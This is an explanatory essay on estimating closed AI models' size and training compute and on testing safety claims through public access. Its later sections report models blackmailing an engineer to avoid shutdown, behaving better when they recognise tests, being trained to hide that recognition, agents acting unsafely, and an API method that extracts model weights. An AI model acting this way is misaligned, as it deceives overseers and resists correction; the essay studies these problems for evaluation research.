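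Rumours about GPT-4's size were already circulating. In March 2023, the news site Semafor had reported that it had one trillion parameters. In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that it had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes PyTorch co-founder Soumith Chintala, who replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without saying it aloud. OpenAI made no statement.

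Hotz's version comes to 1.76 trillion parameters. The July version has 16 experts of about 111 billion each and 55 billion shared parameters, or 1.83 trillion. The totals are close even though the architectures differ. Several people may have passed on the same total and filled in the details differently, or Hotz may simply have had the number of experts wrong. Since nobody named a source, outsiders can't tell how many people with first-hand knowledge confirmed the figure.

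The archived text contains some mistakes. It gives 560 trillion operations per generated token, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. Its training cost of $63 million, at a dollar per chip-hour, implies that 25,000 chips ran for 105 days. Thompson's one-line summary above the text lists 15 experts with 120 billion parameters each, instead of 16 experts. These discrepancies don't show that the leak is false, but they are a reason to put little trust in the second and third digits of its numbers.

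Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and this figure often serves as a confirmation of the leak. It isn't one, because Epoch AI worked from second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration in Epoch AI's own database as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the leak. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, which means a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 31 either way, or roughly 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Its list of the largest models labels the same estimate "Low-precision".)

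Figures from the start-up Inflection offer a partial check on the leaked value. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of the compute used for GPT-4, and it had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the leaked value. But Inflection may have got its figure for GPT-4 from the leak.

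### Size from speed and price

To produce a token, a chip has to read every active parameter from its memory. The speed at which a model writes therefore limits its size:

active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second, about 26.8 trillion for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a model on that server generates 33 tokens a second, fast enough for the quickest human readers, and each parameter takes two bytes, it can have at most about 400 billion active parameters, since the chips must read all of them for each token. Patel and Wong put the practical limit nearer 300 billion because the chips also have to read their record of the conversation. They argued that GPT-4, which generated text at reading speed on older chips, had to be a mixture of experts, since a model with over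 a trillion parameters could not run that fast if it used them all for every token. This supports the leaked architecture only if one already accepts the leaked total, because a much smaller ordinary model could have been just as fast.

Batching makes the bound easy to misuse. A server normally answers many people at once, reading the parameters once per step to compute everyone's next token. If 50 customers each receive 30 tokens a second, the server produces 1,500. The formula needs the speed of a single answer, 30 tokens a second, which gives a limit of about 450 billion parameters. Using 1,500 instead gives 9 billion. Batching also loosens the bound for a mixture of experts, because different customers' tokens need different experts. In the leaked design, each token uses two of 16 experts. If the router chose at random, the chance that a batch of 32 tokens would leave a given expert unused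 is (14/16)³², or about 1.4 per cent. The server would have to read nearly the whole model at every step, so outsiders could infer little from its speed about how many parameters each token uses.

Speculative decoding invalidates this upper bound on parameter count. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, a model that outputs 33 tokens a second reads its parameters only 11 times a second, and the limit rises from 400 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters. According to the archived leak, OpenAI might be using this technique, but the source was not sure. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes would raise the limit another fourfold. Outsiders usually don't know which chips the developer uses, either.

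Price has similar problems. *GPT 4.5*, a collection of technical notes, reports that OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. It concludes that the price probably reflects the model's size. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only 1.7 times as much training compute as GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 had ten times as many active parameters, OpenAI would have trained it on about a sixth as many tokens, which seems unlikely. Either the price or the compute estimate must be a poor guide here.

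Anyone who infers a model's size from its price without knowing the company's margin could easily be wrong by a factor of six. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in preparation for selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from them that the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. Revenue was thus about 1.1 times the serving cost in the first period and 6.7 times in the second. These figures are averages for the whole company.

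### Width from output probabilities

The most exact method comes from linear algebra. At its last step, a language model holds its result as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. It multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

scores = W × hidden state

A model's vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while its hidden width h is only a few thousand. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of the output matrix W, whatever the prompt. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, for example, all possible outputs would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. A checker can therefore find h by collecting full outputs for more than h different prompts, stacking them in a table and calculating the table's rank, which is the number of independent directions it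 contains. The checker can also allow for scores being converted to log probabilities, because the conversion subtracts the same constant from every token's score for a given prompt.

Commercial APIs did not return full outputs, but some returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token. A customer could push a token into the visible list with a large bias, note its log probability, and correct for the bias. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary rebuilt the full output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, used this approach to recover the matrix W, up to a change of coordinates, from OpenAI's small models Ada and Babbage for under $20. The recovered widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They match the widths of the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters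 in the GPT-3 paper.

Carlini and colleagues also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. The same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to Carlini's team. This method works only while the developer leaves the necessary API features in place.

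Width alone does not determine size. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, four parts in the attention mechanism and eight in the rest, so

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Multiplying 12 by the number of layers and the square of the width approximates a standard transformer's parameter count. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this gives 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. If gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096, the formula gives 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers, a common choice at that width, and 12.9 billion with 64. Its total could be several times larger if it is a mixture of experts.

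### Size from what a model remembers

Two methods published in 2026 need only a model's text answers. They rely on the fact that a model with more parameters can memorise more.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, chose 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the American constitution, on the assumption that every large training set contains them many times over. Each query gives the model 4 to 24 words from somewhere in a text and asks for the next word. With 100 passages at each of six lengths, five versions of the prompt and four obscure texts for comparison, the method takes 123,000 queries per model. Nikolić then reduces all the accuracy scores to one number, z, that best separates the models, and fits a curve to 19 open models of known size:

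parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

A model with z = 2 would have about 142 billion parameters. None of the 19 models is a mixture of experts. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound. If the largest of the 19 that a new model clearly beats is bigger than this bound, Nikolić uses that model's size as the lower bound instead.

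On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, every lower bound was correct, but the bounds ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. For one of the models, WizardLM-2, the curve gives a full estimate of 302 billion parameters, but the model has 176 billion. This contradicts Nikolić's argument that the full estimate cannot exceed a mixture-of-experts model's total size because each prediction uses only some of the parameters. The lower bound for WizardLM-2 was correct only because it is half the full estimate, so the 16 correct bounds are less reassuring than they seem.

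Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tests obscure facts instead, such as the year somebody founded a minor museum or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Better training methods can teach a small model to reason, but it cannot work out a founding year and has to store it. Li asked 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, dropped 89 ambiguous ones from the scoring, and fitted a line to 93 open models:

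accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters thus adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Li's published estimates imply a constant of about 0.242. GPT-4.1 answered 77.2 per cent correctly, so its estimated size is 10^((0.772 − 0.242) / 0.159), or about 2,200 billion parameters. The 90 per cent range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Li warns that estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain because only two of the open models are that large.

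Accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses. On Li's line, if a model declines five in every hundred questions it could have answered correctly, its estimated size halves. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

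Li's line also provides a way to check the GPT-4 leak without relying on anyone's sources. GPT-4 scored 68.6 per cent, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 190 billion to 2 trillion. The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is near the top of that range, so the score supports it only weakly, and a model a third of that size would fit better.

Nikolić and Li both tested several recent closed models:

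| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, full estimate | Li, estimate | Li, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 563 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

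Li's figures for the two Claude models are for versions that reason before answering. The lower bounds are consistent with Li's ranges, but the two methods rank the models differently by size. Nikolić's full estimates make Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than four times the size of GPT-4.1, while Li's make GPT-4.1 nearly three times the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's refusals could explain part of the difference, as could OpenAI's post-training if it discourages its models from reciting books. Until somebody discloses a true size, size rankings of closed models from different companies are not very reliable.

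For gpt-3.5-turbo, Nikolić gives a full estimate of 17 billion parameters and a lower bound of 9 billion. The model's width of 4,096 suggests 6 to 13 billion if it is an ordinary transformer. The comparison is rough because OpenAI sold several versions under that name, but agreement within a factor of three between two unrelated methods is better evidence than two calculations from the same leak.

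### Compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and Epoch AI uses this relationship when it has no information about the hardware or data. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known. It then reads the curve backwards for the unknown model and takes the median over all benchmarks. With x for the base-10 logarithm of compute, a simple S-shaped curve and its inverse are

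score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

With invented values of k = 2 and m = 24.5, a score of 88 per cent gives x = 25.5, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A score of 90 per cent gives 4 × 10²⁵. The estimate becomes very sensitive to the score near the top of the scale, where going from 97 to 98 per cent raises it from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁶. Leaked test questions would inflate the compute estimate along with the score.

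Epoch AI tested how well training compute can be estimated from benchmark scores by leaving out models with known compute and estimating theirs. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it was 4.6 × 10²⁴, against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek trained its model unusually efficiently, and a high score can come from either efficient training or more compute. Since training methods keep improving, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones.

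Outsiders can very rarely check an estimate for a closed model against a later disclosure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $40 million, it would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 per hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmarks is 3.6 × 10²⁵. The agreement is encouraging, but the remark is too vague to be a strict test. From a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, wide enough to include almost any plausible estimate.

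### Training data from tokenisers and published plots

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, contains some evidence about what was in the training data, which none of the methods above reveals. Developers often publish it so that customers can count the tokens they pay for. A common kind starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most common.

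Suppose, with invented numbers, that "th" makes up 30 of every thousand pairs in English text and 4 in computer code, while a double space makes up 1 in English and 40 in code. If the tokeniser merged the double space before "th", the share of code c must satisfy

40c + 1 × (1 − c) ≥ 4c + 30 × (1 − c)

so c is at least 45 per cent. Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, collected many thousands of such inequalities from the merge list and used linear programming to find the mixture that fits them best. They estimated that about 60 per cent of the text behind the GPT-3.5 tokeniser, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4, was code, and that 39 per cent of the text behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. A developer can build its tokeniser from a different mixture than the one it trains the model on, so this is indirect evidence about the model. It also gives only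 broad categories and cannot show whether a particular book or benchmark was included.

A published graph can hold more data than its authors meant to release. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper described how a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

DeepMind did not publish the underlying results, but it plotted them. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the size, compute and loss of about 240 training runs without DeepMind's help, using the position and colour of the points in the image file, and fitted the equation again. The new values differed from DeepMind's. The paper also found DeepMind's stated uncertainty far too small. Justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original authors then acknowledged that DeepMind's fitting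 program had stopped too early.

The same technique would yield less from the GPT-4 report. A reader who measured the points in OpenAI's graph of predicted loss could estimate the curve's exponent and the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, but not the absolute amount of compute.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

Training compute has become harder to estimate for recent models. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no figure for several of the later ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark method doesn't work for reasoning models, because they also gain from the computing they do while answering. The largest estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, about 22 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI rates it high-precision because xAI and Elon Musk had talked publicly about the chips and the training time. Its figure for Claude Opus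 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative.

A model trained with more compute is no longer reliably newer or better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining tenfold and still get the same performance. For example, a developer could replace a run with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with one that used $20 million and $2 million.

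Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because the methods required many experiments, which are slow and expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This is an informed guess about the company's motives. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted. It is unclear whether to count the compute used by a larger model that wrote some of the training text.

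There is no settled figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI lists it as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its estimate for GPT-4. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to spread the training over several clusters while aiming for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. In early December 2026, three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, none of the ten items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* was an estimate of a particular model's training compute. The items covered company spending, chips and data centres, among other subjects.

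Company filings also give evidence of total spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $6 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a rough ceiling on the compute for any one model trained in those six months, but it is almost 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic does not separate training from research, or give the share of its work that runs on each of its four kinds of chip. It also redacted the total of its computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

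Electric power sets a similar ceiling. In Epoch AI's formula, an H100 draws 700 watts, the rest of the server raises this by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other losses add 8 per cent, for a total of nearly 1.4 kilowatts. One gigawatt can therefore run about 730,000 H100s. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, but it has not disclosed how it divides this capacity between models. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so outsiders can infer very little about any one run from a company's total capacity.

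OpenAI could very easily end the uncertainty about its own models. Stanford CRFM gives full credit for a training-compute figure with one significant digit and a description of how the developer measured it. OpenAI disclosed neither for o3, and also received no credit for hardware, duration or energy use.

### Which safety questions an estimate can answer

Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Epoch AI notes, and some laws use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates are accurate enough to classify models that are far from the threshold. If the typical error is a factor of two, a model estimated at 10²⁶ FLOP is almost certainly over it, while one estimated at 1.2 × 10²⁵ could be on either side. Epoch AI lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, but it cannot confidently rule out that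 they exceed it.

Size also matters for security. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters of two bytes each, a copy takes up 3.6 terabytes. A thief could carry it on one large disk, but would need about 45 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Even if the parameter estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the model would still fit on one large disk and need many chips to load.

A compute estimate can help readers judge how ambitious some of a report's claims are. OpenAI said that it predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of those runs took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/150 of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI would then have extrapolated from models far smaller than GPT-3, which it had published three years earlier.

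Estimates of a model's size or training compute do not help outsiders check most claims about its behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, or judge whether the developer's tests were sound. They are also becoming a worse guide to dangerous abilities. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and other useful tasks, though it probably took less compute to train.

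## Testing safety claims through public access

Claims about a model's behaviour seem easier to check than claims about its size or training, because anyone with an API account can ask it for something it should refuse. Such requests can reveal a failure, but even a thousand good answers can't rule one out, because the model may fail on the next request.

A single failure disproves only the claim that a model never misbehaves, which developers rarely make. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-4 report that users could still bring out bad behaviour. Most reports claim only that failures are rare, so an outsider has to count failures to check the claim.

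### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests of a certain kind, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, ten million similar requests from customers would produce about 30,000 failures. There may also be none, but 1,000 trials are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

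| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

To bring the last column down to one failure, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure, three times the number of requests in question. Finding a failure also leaves the rate uncertain, since one failure in 1,000 trials is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

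Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes some critics' conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless and calculates when a clean result, one with no failures, is informative. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. A clean result on it is about 14 times as likely if a model fails on 0.5 per cent of such requests as if it fails on 1 per cent, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For failure rates of 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and catastrophic failures would presumably be rare.

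Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, correctly adds that at a failure rate of 1 per cent a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 requests, so even a single failure favours the lower rate.

The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often include many versions of the same question. Kaur suggests dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 questions count as about 530 independent ones, and the upper bound nearly doubles to 0.57 per cent. Few reports give the figures needed for even this rough correction.

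A reader also has to check what the developer counted. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had given an answer worse than a refusal on four of the prompts, or 1.2 per cent. Customers receive individual answers, however, and Kaur points out that nobody can work out from the report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

Most importantly, the bound covers only the kind of request in the sample. Suppose a model never fails on the kind tested, but fails on 5 per cent of another kind that makes up 2 per cent of all requests. A thousand tests would find no failures, but ten million requests would produce 10,000. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark queries resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Most users are not attackers,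 though, so the benchmarks could still be a fair sample of attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

### Safeguards and unknown effort

RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines a model with a user interface, safety filters and other software. An API customer tests the system. When a filter blocks a request, the tester sees a refusal and often cannot tell whether the model would have complied, so the result applies only to the system with its current filter.

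Open weights let outsiders test a model with and without its developer's filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 through its developer's service, with the filter on, and through another company that hosted the official weights without a filter. The model reasoned before answering only in the first set-up, so a difference between the results could come from either the filter or the reasoning. A third run, with reasoning but no filter, would separate their effects.

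Outsiders also rarely know how hard a developer's testers tried. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which the testers first use the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and report how often they bring it out. They also need to know how often the procedure produces a harmful result from an acceptable model. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time on an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time on an acceptable one, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. If the rates are 90 and 85 per cent, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Readers can't see this difference from the usual success rate alone, because it is 90 per cent in both cases. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report these rates.

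Skilled testers adapt each question to the previous answer, so a hundred such questions from one expert make up a single trial. A report that counts them as separate trials will state far too tight a bound on the failure rate.

### Scoring rules that make rates incomparable

Developers often summarise attacks on a model with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers got a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates may measure different things. Extra tries raise the rate, as they do a benchmark score. If a model gives a harmful answer on 1 per cent of tries, a test with one try per request records a rate of about 1 per cent, but a test with 50 tries per request records 39 per cent. In one published comparison, one method was allowed one try per request and the other was allowed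 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran a published set of 160 requests on Llama 2, an older open model. The original study took one answer per request and recorded a failure on 31 per cent of them. The new study took 50 answers per request, counted a request as a failure if any answer failed, and found a rate of 83 per cent. It also used different settings and a different grader, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

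Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, the team judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe in the results.

The grader, usually another AI model, introduces a further error:

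recorded rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of good answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of all requests. The grader is right 80 per cent of the time on each, yet it reports a failure rate of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, so a safety ranking of the two would reflect only the grader's mistakes. This happens if the grader catches 76 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its good answers, but catches 90 per cent of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its good answers.

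False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If 0.1 per cent of a model's answers are failures, a grader that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers would flag 1.1 per cent of all answers, and about eleven in twelve of those would be harmless. An outsider who claims to have found failures therefore has to read the flagged answers and publish enough of them for others to judge, leaving out any dangerous details.

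### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by looking for remarks such as "this may be a test" in the model's written reasoning. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits in 2025, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

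A fall in this rate can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute that Anthropic published in 2026:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

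The first row suggests that the newer model recognised more tests but mentioned this less often, although the second row alone would suggest that it recognised fewer. The first row isn't a direct measure either, because the question may prompt a model to think of something that had not occurred to it during the test.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card in which Anthropic weakened internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run this experiment. Donnelly and colleagues, however, cite a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most a small effect on the answers.

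These findings are compatible if the written remarks do not drive the behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to use a certain programming habit more often in tests than in ordinary work. When they removed every detectable remark about tests from its reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained between the two settings. The experiment shows that a model can act on recognising a test without mentioning it, but because the habit was trained in deliberately, it does not show how often commercial models do so.

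The tester's apparent identity can also affect the result. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the non-profit lab Transluce ran an experiment changing only who the user appeared to be. Models answered people who seemed to work at AI companies more cautiously. The average effect was small, but in newer models the reasoning no longer showed that the model had recognised the person. A tester who identifies herself as a safety researcher may therefore get slightly better behaviour than an ordinary customer.

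The training record matters here because a fall in remarks about tests has at least two explanations. The model may recognise tests less often, or the developer may have trained it, deliberately or by accident, not to mention them. Donnelly and colleagues showed that the second is possible by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning and to put a § sign in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The original model remarked that a question looked like a test question on 34.5 per cent of MMLU questions. The trained model did so on 17 per cent, but included the § sign on 99.7 per cent.

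The sign is an imperfect measure of whether the model recognises a test. In a test that tempts the model to misbehave while working as an agent, the original model remarked on the tester's intent in 13.5 per cent of runs, but the trained model gave the sign in only 0.2 per cent. The trained model may have learned to react to the look of exam questions more than to tests in general. The team also tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's internal activations, and none was reliable. White-box access would therefore not yet settle whether a model recognises a test. A developer could help by stating whether it penalised remarks about tests during training or removed them from the training examples.

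### Training that resembled the test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models from several companies sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic then wrote tens of thousands of similar scenarios and used such material to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

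An outsider who ran the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 would have measured the rate correctly but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Anthropic doubted the test for a different reason, and left the full results out of Haiku 4.5's system card because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and gave them three tests of this kind.

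| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored about the same, but the one trained on advice did better on a separate, broader audit and needed only 3 million tokens of training text, against 85 million for the other. The advice text dealt with users' dilemmas and looked quite different from the test, so it could not simply have taught the model to pass. Anthropic designed the tests, the training and the audit, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that models with similar scores on one test can behave differently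 elsewhere, depending on how they were trained.

An outsider might write new scenarios, much as GSM1k provides new problems for school mathematics. This helps, but the outsider has to guess which scenarios are new to the model. The training record would show that, and also whether the model had read about the test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, descriptions of safety tests in the training text may make a model behave more safely in such tests, even if the model never mentions them.

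Developers do not always know everything their training rewarded. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company screens its reinforcement-learning tasks for flaws that could reward bad behaviour. The screening found many problems but missed others, so the company trained the model on some faulty tasks. Anthropic had not measured how well the screening works, and it removed some of the surrounding text in the report to protect its intellectual property.

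Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders will have to review the training run because tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Apollo plans to conduct such reviews and would benefit from demand for them, but the Sonnet 4.5 case supports its argument.

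### What outsiders have established anyway

Outsiders can still find failures, measure how often they occur under stated conditions and publish the results. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested whether AI agents notice risks before they act. Some of its scenarios offer no safe way to complete the task, so an agent that carries it out has failed. The researchers graded the agent's output on how clearly it identified the danger, from not mentioning it to predicting what could go wrong.

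Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1, an open-weights model, predicted the harm in 58 to 67 per cent of these cases. The leading models showed no sign of noticing a risk in about 20 per cent of cases, and they acted unsafely in 64 to 77 per cent of those. These figures imply that a leading model acted unsafely without noticing any danger in roughly one case in seven. Models with only a vague sense of danger, the lowest level of awareness above none, still acted unsafely in 75 to 95 per cent of cases.

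These rates apply to scenarios designed to have no safe solution, and ordinary tasks would produce fewer failures. In these scenarios, the study shows that unsafe actions are common and often follow a failure to see the risk. A developer claiming that its agent reliably recognises danger would have to explain this result, whatever the training data contains.

*SayDo* (2026) compared what models do in a single exchange with what they do when they control a simulated robot step by step. On hazardous tasks where the researchers could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of single exchanges and 6 per cent of robot episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. The other two open-weights models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a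 test.

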